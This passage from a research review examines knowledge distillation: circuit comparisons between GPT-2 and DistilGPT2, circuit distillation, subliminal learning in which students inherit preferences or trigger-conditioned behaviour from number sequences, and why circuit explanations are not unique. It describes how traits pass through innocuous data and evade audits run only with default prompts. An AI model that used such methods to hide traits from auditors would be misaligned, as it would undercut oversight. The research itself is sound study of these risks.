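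The researchers tried two other losses. One also matches how the outputs respond to small changes in the input, and the other makes the student's second-to-last layer informative about the teacher's. Both reduced the student's reliance on the easy cues in some cases, but neither transferred the teacher's cues completely. The second brought the student's outputs closest to the teacher's, but it lowered accuracy by around 40% for the same amount of training.

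Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, looked at which combinations of words affect a model's answer. They hid words from the prompt and measured v, the log-odds of the correct answer. For two words, the interaction is

v(both words) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

In a prompt that explains what a "green hand" is, for example, the two words together point to "beginner" more than they do separately. A similar formula covers larger combinations. The researchers listed the strongest 10% of interactions in the teacher and in each student, a smaller pretrained model from the teacher's family, and measured how much the lists overlapped.

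| Student | Before distillation | After training on the teacher's text | Range across six distillation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 19.8% | 27.0% | 23.1–27.0% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 22.0% | 26.5% | 21.5–26.5% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 21.4% | 21.6% | 21.6–31.6% |

Two random lists would overlap by 10%, so the students already had something in common with their teachers before distillation, which usually added a little more. Even the best student lacked more than two thirds of its teacher's strongest interactions. The table compares distilled students with students that had no further training, so some of the gain may come from learning the task rather than from the teacher. Interactions also describe only the models' outputs, not the steps inside them.

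### GPT-2 and DistilGPT2

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared circuits inside a teacher, the 12-layer GPT-2 small, and its student, the 6-layer DistilGPT2. Hugging Face trained DistilGPT2 on GPT-2's output probabilities and on ordinary text. Each model had to continue a sequence of numbers, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", with the filler words changing each time. Both gave the correct next number a clearly higher logit than the last number shown, by an average of 6.12 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2.

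To find each circuit, they removed attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time, replacing each component's activity with its average activity on scrambled prompts. They went through the layers backward and then forward, keeping each component whose removal reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. They then tested the connections between components in the same way. Each model kept about 80% of its logit difference when only the circuit was left intact, and slightly preferred the wrong answer when the circuit was removed.

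They then used attention patterns, probes and transplants of activity between prompts to work out what the important heads do. The table shows the share of the logit difference each model loses without a given head, with the loss in logits in parentheses.

| Role of the head | In the teacher | In the student | Loss in teacher | Loss in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds repeated items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 28% (1.7) | – |
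| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% (2.0) | 88% (3.3) |
| Moves the numbers to the last position | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% (2.5) | 73% (2.7) |
| Finds the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% (2.1) | 78% (2.9) |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student depends more heavily on fewer components and lacks the teacher's backups. The percentages exaggerate this because the student starts with a smaller logit difference. The head that moves the numbers has about the same effect in both models when measured in logits.

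Removing one component lowers performance by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in its student, DistilGPT2. The student has half as many components, so we would expect each one to matter twice as much if the total effect stayed the same. Instead, each matters about four times as much. The ratio is about 2.7 for BERT, an older language model, and its student DistilBERT, and 2.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron. Both of those students also have half as many layers as their teachers.

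The feed-forward blocks changed as well. The blocks in the teacher's layers 9 and 10 both help produce the next number, and a single block in the student's layer 4 resembles both. The block in the teacher's layer 8 slightly favors repeating the last number, and Haskins and Adams found nothing like it in the student.

Even a head that kept its role in the student could behave differently. For the head that finds the next number, the correct number was among the five tokens it promotes most 87% of the time in the teacher and 97% in the student. The last number shown, which is wrong, was among those five tokens 59% of the time in the teacher but only 4% in the student. An auditor who studied only the student would miss that the teacher's head often promotes this wrong number too.

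### Inherited layers

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, note that DistilGPT2's developers initialized it with every other layer of GPT-2 rather than with random weights. This may explain much of the resemblance between the two models. In the table above, each of the three heads that survived has the same number in the teacher and the student (4, 11 and 1). If training had assigned these roles at random among the 12 heads in each layer, all three numbers would match about once in 1,700 tries. The obvious explanation is that the student's layers 2, 3 and 4 began as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9.

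The other students in Haskins and Adams's comparison also started with weights from their teachers. DistilBERT started with every other layer of BERT. Minitron started with 16 of Llama's 32 layers and was then trained to match Llama's outputs.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka examined two other circuits in GPT-2 and DistilGPT2. One handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. GPT-2 gave a valid year 94% of the time and DistilGPT2 87%. Two early attention heads that encode the starting year had strong effects in both models. GPT-2 also relies on head 1 in layer 9 to compare years, and head 1 in layer 4 of DistilGPT2 had a similar attention pattern, with a correlation of 0.945.

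Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as active remapping, in which the student moves a late-layer mechanism into its shallower stack. But the two heads involved are the same ones that find the next number in Haskins and Adams's task. If the student's layer 4 began as a copy of layer 9, the student had the head from the start, and distillation didn't need to move it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they haven't checked the rest of the causal chain.

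The other circuit chooses between "Mary" and "John" in the task described earlier. GPT-2 picked the right name 94.8% of the time, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured only 35.2% for DistilGPT2, which is worse than guessing. They suggest, but didn't test, that the student may tend to pick whichever name appears twice. None of the student heads they matched to the teacher's name-moving heads attended selectively to the right name.

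They also tested seven of the circuit's early heads by comparing the same layer and position in both models, and most had negligible effects in the student. However, matching heads aren't always in the same layer. Haskins and Adams found that the teacher's layer 4 head 11, which attends to the previous word, has its counterpart in the student's layer 2. Some of the early heads may therefore still work in the student, but in different layers.

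The failure on names shows that inheriting layers isn't always enough to preserve an ability. The student seems to have inherited layer 9, which contains two of the teacher's name-moving heads, yet it can't do the task. The circuit is a long chain in which heads in layers 7 and 8 influence those in layers 9 to 11. Removing every other layer may have broken the chain, and training on GPT-2's outputs didn't repair it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that circuits survive if their critical steps fit within the student's depth, but they note that two circuits in one pair of models can't establish this.

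Neither study trained a randomly initialized six-layer student on GPT-2's outputs, so we can't tell how much of the resemblance comes from distillation and how much from the copied layers.

### What does an alignment score of 0.95 mean?

Comparing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also proposed an automatic score. They remove each component in turn and record its influence, scaled so that the most influential component in each model has a value of 1. They then pair every teacher component with the student component of the same type whose activity is most similar. The score is the average over all pairs of

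S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|),

where S is the similarity of the pair's activity, and I_T and I_S are their influences in the teacher and the student. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.3 contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If neither component has any influence on the task, the pair contributes the full 0.9.

The table gives some of the scores and the student's average logit difference. A negative difference means the student gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

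| Teacher and student | Task | Alignment score | Student's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron | Numbers | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Numbers | 0.95 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Number words | 0.94 | −1.7 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Names | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Numbers | 0.89 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 and DistilBERT | Numbers | 0.77 | −0.2 |

The last pair score 0.77, even though they aren't teacher and student and have different architectures. A score of 0.95 is therefore much less impressive than it would be if unrelated models scored near zero. It's unclear why these two score so high, since separately trained networks have no shared coordinates in which their activity should look alike. The right baseline for DistilGPT2 may be higher than 0.77, because a separately trained model with GPT-2's design would probably resemble GPT-2 more than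 DistilBERT does.

A student can also score above 0.9 on a task it can't do, as DistilGPT2 does on both number words and names. One reason is that the score averages over every component, and most have little to do with the task. GPT-2 has 156 heads and feed-forward blocks, and only about 30 belong to the circuit for numbers. The other 126 could bring the score to 0.81 even if those 30 contributed nothing.

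The matching is also lenient, because several teacher components can be matched to the same student component. But requiring one-to-one matches raised the score for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 from 0.865 to 0.893, presumably because half of the teacher's components then had no match and were left out of the average.

These two values are lower than the 0.95 in the table because Haskins and Adams used 100 examples for them instead of 384. Changing the number of examples shifted the score by more than the difference between the GPT-2 and BERT pairs in the table, although the reported confidence interval for the GPT-2 pair is only about 0.001 wide. The three teacher-student pairs ranked in the same order in every variant of the score that the researchers tried. The score may therefore help a developer choose between students, but no particular value shows that a student uses its teacher's mechanism.

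### Training on the teacher's circuit

If matching outputs doesn't transfer the mechanism, a developer can add a loss term that trains the student to match the mechanism too. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) did this with Llama 3 models, using a teacher with 8 billion parameters and pretrained students with 1 and 3 billion. One task was to remember which object is in which box, and the other was to work out what a character in a story believes, for example about where a book is after someone moved it in the character's absence.

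The researchers first identified the attention heads that matter for each task. They then paired heads by their importance. If a student's accuracy falls to 66% without a certain head, its partner is the teacher head whose removal leaves the teacher's accuracy closest to 66%. The loss is

L_total = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA), summed over the paired heads.

L_task trains the student to give the teacher's answers, and λ sets the weight of the second term. CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares two heads by their similarity matrices, and equals 1 if the matrices match up to scale. Training changes only the students' circuit heads, which make up 11% to 15% of all their heads.

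| Training of the 3-billion-parameter student | Accuracy on boxes | Accuracy on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 77% | 62% |
| Teacher's answers and paired heads | 82% | 65% |
| Teacher's answers and randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
| Teacher's answers and whole layers | 79% | 63% |
| (Teacher) | 85% | 76% |

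Wadhwa and colleagues also looked inside the smaller student after training it on the box task, because better accuracy doesn't prove that the mechanism transferred. The average CKA between paired heads was 0.37 before training, 0.41 after training on the teacher's answers alone, and 0.71 with the added loss. The added loss rewards CKA directly, so the last figure isn't surprising, but two other measurements support it. In the teacher, certain heads attend to the object in the box that the question is about. The student's matching heads gave that object 37% of their attention before training, 44% after training on answers alone, and 56% with the added loss. When the researchers ranked heads by their causal effect on the answer, the correlation between the teacher's ranking and the student's was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers alone, and 0.55 with the added loss.

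These experiments give direct evidence that a student can learn a teacher's answers while its internals remain nearly as different from the teacher's as before. Even with the added loss, the student's internals matched the teacher's only partly. Pairing heads by a single measure of importance may be one reason, because equally important heads can do different jobs.

Circuit distillation requires access to the teacher's activations, a known circuit for the task, and a student that can already do the task to some extent. Someone with only black-box access to a model therefore can't use circuit distillation to build a copy for inspection. A developer could use it to transfer a mechanism that researchers already understand into a smaller model.

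### Learning from text alone

Many students learn only from text that a teacher has written. In this method, often called sequence-level distillation, the student minimizes −log P_S(y), where y is a text from the teacher and P_S(y) is the probability the student gives it. If the teacher samples from its full probabilities and the text is unlimited, this loss has the same minimum as L at a temperature of 1. The student could therefore, in principle, recover the teacher's probabilities from text alone.

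In practice, a training set contains only one or a few continuations of each prompt. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.00001, that token appears about once in 100,000 samples from the same prompt. Yet the argument that equal probabilities determine the last layer depends on the logarithms of such small probabilities. If the developer always takes the teacher's most likely token, no amount of text will reveal these probabilities.

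*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested sequence-level distillation and two methods that use the teacher's probabilities. The students were pretrained Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training on the teacher's text improved average scores in mathematics and commonsense reasoning, but not in following instructions. Across the three methods, students that agreed more often with their teacher weren't reliably better at mathematics, and students that did well didn't necessarily repeat the teacher's reasoning steps.

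Ramesh and colleagues measured how closely the models' reasoning matched by comparing the wording of the student's and teacher's written solutions. Such overlap is weak evidence about mechanism, because a student can copy the teacher's phrasing without copying its computation, or do the same computation and phrase the solution differently.

The word interactions that Wang and colleagues measured are better evidence, but the results are mixed. Training on the teacher's text, without its probabilities, brought the small GPT-2 student's interactions closer to its teacher's than the five other methods did, but it made almost no difference to the LLaMA student's. Wadhwa and colleagues also left out probabilities when they trained students only on answers, and those students' paired heads hardly moved toward the teacher's.

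A student can still learn more than its teacher's outputs appear to contain. Mason-Williams and colleagues showed that a student can copy a specific error they had trained into its teacher. Students that start from the same weights as their teacher can even pick up its traits from data unrelated to those traits.

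## Can a student inherit traits that its training data does not show?

A language model can acquire its teacher's preference for an animal by training on number sequences the teacher wrote. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy came to prefer owls too. The effect is usually much stronger when the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, and a short calculation shows why. Weaker transfer also occurs between different models, possibly for other reasons.

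### A preference hidden in numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure for open models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. Give the model an instruction such as "You love cats." This is the teacher. Ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
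3. Train the student, a copy of the model without the instruction, on the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student about its favorite animal in many different ways.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) ran this experiment on the same Qwen model. The student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, up from 3.1% before training. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, chose cats 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't by itself create the preference.

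Cloud and colleagues also tested whether a model could identify the animal just by reading the numbers. They put hundreds or thousands of the examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them, and the model could not identify the animal (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*). Shuffling the numbers across the answers sharply reduced the transfer, as did changing the student model. For example, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

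Students can inherit skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a phrase, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student trained only on number sequences, but answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French and none of the prompts with male names.

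In the same study, a language model also learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. After a student was trained on unrelated text from this teacher, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the small network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The predictions of a student that learned from the chosen tokens explained none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

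### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier, which is easier to analyze. In Li and colleagues' version, the network has one output for each of the ten digits and some auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning, all computed from the same hidden layer. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the digit outputs.

The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It never received digit images, labels or the teacher's digit outputs, yet it classified 75% of digits correctly. A student with different starting weights classified 9.5% correctly, about the same as guessing.

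The auxiliary outputs are informative because they are computed from the hidden layer, which digit training changed. Accuracy stayed at chance when Li and colleagues froze the student's hidden layer and trained only the auxiliary output weights, but it reached 73% when they froze the output weights and trained only the hidden layer.

### Why a shared start pulls the student toward the teacher

For example, a network might have one adjustable weight, w. For input x, its hidden activity is wx, its main output is 2wx, and its auxiliary output is 3wx. The teacher and student both start at w = 1, and training on the main task moves the teacher to w = 1.5.

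The student is then trained to match the teacher's auxiliary output at x = 1, where the teacher gives 4.5 and the student gives 3. If the loss is half the squared difference, its gradient is 3 × (3 − 4.5) = −4.5. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises the student's weight to 1.45. This raises the student's main output at x = 1 from 2 to 2.9, close to the teacher's 3, even though the student was not trained on the main output. The input x = −1 would have produced the same step.

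The same argument works with many weights. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared start. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs have changed by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each matched output. One gradient step of size η on the squared difference moves the student's weights by

δ = ηJᵀJΔ.

The inner product of the student's step with the teacher's change is then

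Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever inputs we choose. It makes progress toward the teacher unless JΔ is zero, meaning that the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the matched outputs.

Moving toward the teacher in weight space does not guarantee that the student acquires the teacher's trait. Cloud and colleagues' theorem connects the two by assuming that the teacher took a single small gradient step on its own loss. Δ then points in the direction that reduces the teacher's loss fastest, so a student step with a positive component along Δ also reduces that loss. For the digit classifier, this means the student gets better at reading digits.

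### Many steps and distant teachers

In practice, teachers and students train for many steps. After the first step, the student no longer has the initial weights it shared with the teacher, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its later steps will help with the teacher's task.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied the digit experiment with three auxiliary outputs, comparing the gradient for matching those outputs with the gradient for classifying digits at each of about 300 training steps. The two were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. The student reached 55% accuracy.

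They then repeated the training, but whenever the two gradients were positively aligned, they removed the part of the student's update that pointed along the digit gradient. Accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well as before. So the tiny alignment added up over training to nearly all of the effect. The students from the two runs match the teacher equally well on noise, but only one can read digits, so the auxiliary outputs don't determine the digit outputs. Ordinary gradient descent from the shared starting weights happens to reach weights that can also read digits.

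The student's accuracy also depends on how far the teacher's weights move from the shared start during training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) varied this distance. As it grew, accuracy first rose, because a larger change in the teacher gives a clearer signal. Accuracy fell once the teacher had moved so far that the slopes in J no longer described the change in its outputs.

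### How much of the start must they share?

In the one-weight example, suppose the student's auxiliary output were −3wx instead of 3wx. Matching the teacher's auxiliary output of 4.5 at x = 1 would then require w = −1.5, which would make the student's main output −3, the opposite of the teacher's. The student needs to map its hidden activity to outputs in the same way as the teacher, and this may matter more than having the same hidden weights.

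In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for digits by giving different parts of the student new random weights. A student with new hidden layers could still learn to classify digits if it had enough auxiliary outputs. New weights for the auxiliary outputs severely reduced the transfer, and new weights for the digit outputs eliminated it. Transfer also occurred when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network, as long as the student and teacher had the same output weights.

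As with a language model's last layer, matching enough outputs determines the hidden vector. Because the teacher and student share their auxiliary output weights, their hidden vectors must agree, at least on the training inputs. The student can then classify digits from this vector because the teacher's digit output weights stay close to their starting values, which the student shares. In Li and colleagues' control, the student had different starting weights, presumably including its output weights, which would explain why it learned nothing about digits.

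### What does the student learn inside?

In language models, one candidate is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden activity to change its behavior. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how the instruction to love an animal changes the teacher's hidden activity on average. It compared this with the average change in the student's hidden activity from training on the teacher's numbers. The two changes pointed in similar directions.

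They then intervened at both ends of the process:

- Adding the student's vector to the original model made it express the preference. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the preference.
- Generating numbers with the teacher's vector in place of the instruction still passed on the preference. Removing the vector from the instructed teacher almost eliminated the transfer.

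This account also suggests why traits pass best between copies of one model. Adding a "cat" vector to a model slightly changes the numbers it writes, in ways that depend on that model's particular weights. Another copy can reproduce those changes by learning the same vector, but in a different model the "cat" vector may change the numbers differently. Blank and colleagues found that adding a model's own vector usually helped it predict the numbers it had written under the corresponding instruction. Adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen, a different model.

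Hadley and Gultepe found further evidence that such accidents matter. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as the starting point for both teacher and student. The transfer of traits became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

But the steering vector is only part of the explanation. Hadley and Gultepe compared students of teachers given an instruction with students of teachers given a steering vector. Both kinds of student came to prefer the animal, but only the students of steered teachers contained a recognizable copy of the vector. When the researchers froze the model and trained only a steering vector on the numbers, the preference transferred from steered teachers but not reliably from instructed ones. They calculated the animal vectors differently from Blank and colleagues, which may account for part of the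 disagreement. Even so, students with the same preference had different internal changes, so a trait alone is not enough to infer the mechanism.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar limit for skills. A steering vector trained directly to predict the small random network did as well as the subliminal student on inputs within the training range. Outside that range, the vector explained 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%.

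### Does it depend on the training method?

Most of these experiments trained only LoRA adapters, whose rank controls how complex a change they can make. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also failed to produce subliminal learning when they trained all the weights or used SGD instead of Adam.

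These failures probably came from the training settings. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, produced the effect at every rank, and also when training all the weights, with a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it in a small model by training all the weights with plain SGD.

Whether an inherited trait appears can still depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves in up to 98% of its answers with the same prompt, but in about 1% with Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who used only the default prompt would therefore have missed the trait.

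### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested which similarities between teacher and student are necessary for the student to inherit a trait. They used families of small language models whose developers had varied the random starting weights, training data order, training texts, size or architecture. They gave a teacher extra training to make it favor an animal, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The table shows how often students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical gain among those students.

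| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

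In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain, so none of these similarities is necessary. But the gains between different models are usually small, and the largest gains in Pythia often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

"Starting weights" in this table means the random weights before the model learned any language. The theorem assumes that the teacher and student share weights at a later point, when the teacher begins to acquire its trait. Only the first row meets this condition, because models with the same random weights will already differ by then if they learned from data in a different order. Under the theorem, shared weights are sufficient for a helpful first step but not necessary, so the small gains in the other rows contradict only the stronger claim that subliminal learning requires shared weights.

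Traits may also pass through how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared about as often as in the teacher's answers but had no meaningful order. When the teacher and student were the same model, students kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Different models might share some associations between animals and numbers because they learned from similar text, though Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

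### When the teacher's probabilities reveal the trait

Tang and colleagues also used a second method, in which the student writes its own training text:

1. The student receives the first 64 tokens of an ordinary document and writes a continuation.
2. The researchers discard text that mentions the animal or related words.
3. At each position in the continuation, the teacher calculates its probabilities for the next token.
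4. The student adjusts its own probabilities toward the teacher's.

The control students learned in the same way from a teacher whose extra training didn't mention animals. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Students made from the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. In 13 of the pairs, a teacher made from a different model affected the student more than a teacher made from the student's own model did.

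The training text never mentions the animal, but a student can still learn about it from the teacher's next-token probabilities. The teacher that preferred bears had bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the researchers limited the training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, and transfer from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared.

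The two methods therefore seem to provide different kinds of evidence. Most of the strong transfer through number sequences depends on the teacher and student being the same model, whereas much of the signal in the probabilities is information about animals that any model with a similar vocabulary can use. Some transfer between copies remained even without the animal names, so the mechanisms may overlap, a question Tang and colleagues leave open.

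### How much of the teacher passes through a narrow match?

Earlier sections described students that matched their teachers' outputs but lacked much of the teachers' internal mechanisms. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a student that matches its teacher on a narrow set of inputs also acquires behavior that does not appear on those inputs. Zhang and Chen found both outcomes in one experiment.

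Researchers trained a network to classify both digits and clothing, with separate outputs for each. They made a teacher by training a copy of this network further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student began as another copy of the original network and learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs, on pictures of digits. The researchers then checked how often the student confused trousers and sandals.

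A student with four hidden units made the swap about 41% as often as its teacher. Wider networks passed on less of this trait, small convolutional networks passed on almost none of it, and a simulated quantum network passed on 95%.

To explain the differences, Zhang and Chen estimated the part of the teacher's weight change that a student could reconstruct from the digit outputs, then calculated, to first order, how much of the clothing swap that part would produce. It would produce 11% of the swap in the four-unit network, near zero in the convolutional networks and 73% in the quantum one. With only four hidden units, digits and clothing have to share some weights, so a change made for clothing also affects the digit outputs. A larger network can keep the two tasks more separate, so its student can match every digit output and still learn almost nothing about how the teacher classifies clothes.

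## Does looking inside give a unique explanation?

An auditor with access to a model's weights and activations can see every step of its calculation, but a list of billions of multiplications explains very little. Researchers want a short account of which parts of the network do a task and what those parts compute. Many such accounts of the same network can pass the usual tests, even if it has only a handful of units. Some of them differ only in wording, and stricter tests rule out others, but researchers have found no test that always leaves exactly one.

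### Two ways to find an explanation

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. The other is to propose an algorithm and then look for where the network runs it.

Researchers who start with a circuit run it without the rest of the network. The circuit error is the share of inputs for which the circuit's answer differs from the whole network's, and a perfect circuit has an error of zero. They then interpret each unit as a logical operation by choosing a cutoff above which its activity counts as "true". The interpretation has to be consistent, meaning the readings of earlier units must determine the readings of later ones.

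In Network A from the start of the report, ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1), counting a unit as "true" when its activity is above 0.5 gives the earlier reading, "OR but not AND". The first unit's activity can be 0, 1 or 2, so with a cutoff of 1.5 it is interpreted as AND, like the second unit. Both units are then "false" for (0, 0) and (0, 1), but the network's outputs for these inputs differ, so this interpretation fails.

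Researchers who start with an algorithm use interchange interventions. They run the algorithm on one input but replace an intermediate value with its value from another input. They do the same with the activity of the matching units in the network, then compare the algorithm's output with the network's. Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the outputs agree.

For example, we can match OR to A's first unit and AND to its second, and count any output above 0.5 as 1. If we run (0, 0) with the OR value from (1, 1), the algorithm gives 1 and the network gives 2, which counts as 1, so they agree. They also agree for every other pair, so the accuracy is 100%. The rule "exactly one of OR and AND is true" also computes XOR, but it fails this test because on (0, 0) with the AND value from (1, 1), it gives 1 while the network gives −2, which counts as 0. Interventions can therefore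 reject an algorithm even if it gives the right answer on every input.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. For the other strategy, which starts from candidate algorithms, they tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's units with perfect interchange accuracy.

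When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four operations.

Better training didn't solve the problem either. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

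The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. So the problem isn't limited to logic puzzles, but the result is weaker evidence about large networks, because the part they could search was about as small as before.

### How many of them really disagree?

Many of these explanations are nearly the same. In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted. Two of them, "OR and not-both" and "not (both or neither)", match the same two hidden units and differ only in which activity counts as "true". The other two are also relabeled versions of each other. They compute XOR and then combine the result with OR again, which doesn't change the result.

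The choice of cutoff also increases the number of possible interpretations. In one circuit, moving the cutoff on a single unit from about 0 to 0.32 changed the unit's label from "not both" to "neither". The unit responds differently to zero, one and two active inputs, so a two-valued label has to group two of these cases together. Three-valued labels would have avoided this choice. Similarly, "OR but not AND" and "count the active inputs and subtract 2 if both are on" are both correct descriptions of network A, at different levels of detail.

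Disagreements about where a step is computed are harder to dismiss. In the network that fitted four formulas, either of two hidden units could be computing OR, and an auditor who wanted to monitor or remove that step would need to know which one.

### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can look for pairs of different circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such pairs in GPT-2 on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They defined circuits by their edges, the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and set everything outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

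They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that always chose the right name. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46.

This is weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms than it seems. If we delete the smaller circuit from GPT-2, 1,193 of the larger circuit's edges remain, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The larger circuit either needs the 96 edges it shares with the smaller one or works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Its perfect score in isolation doesn't show that it performs the task when the whole model is running.

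Chen and colleagues also argue that the circuits have no indispensable core. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. But 20 random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and those 11 edges alone chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Just three of them chose it 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model had little effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. The researchers found good circuits without any of the three edges only after splitting the task into two sentence patterns.

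How unique a circuit looks also depends on the test it has to pass. With another search method, when circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair shared 6% of their edges. When they had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%.

Different circuits can also be different samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. In this task, the model sees "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The researchers used rare words for some extractions and common words for others. The resulting circuits had different edges, but edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most word groups were enough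 for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Repeating the extraction with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. The search removes edges one at a time, and if two edges are interchangeable, which one it keeps depends on small incidental factors. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly separated the two mechanisms.

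Some differences between circuits are real in ordinary language models too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task. Each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did.

### Removing neurons or replacing their activity

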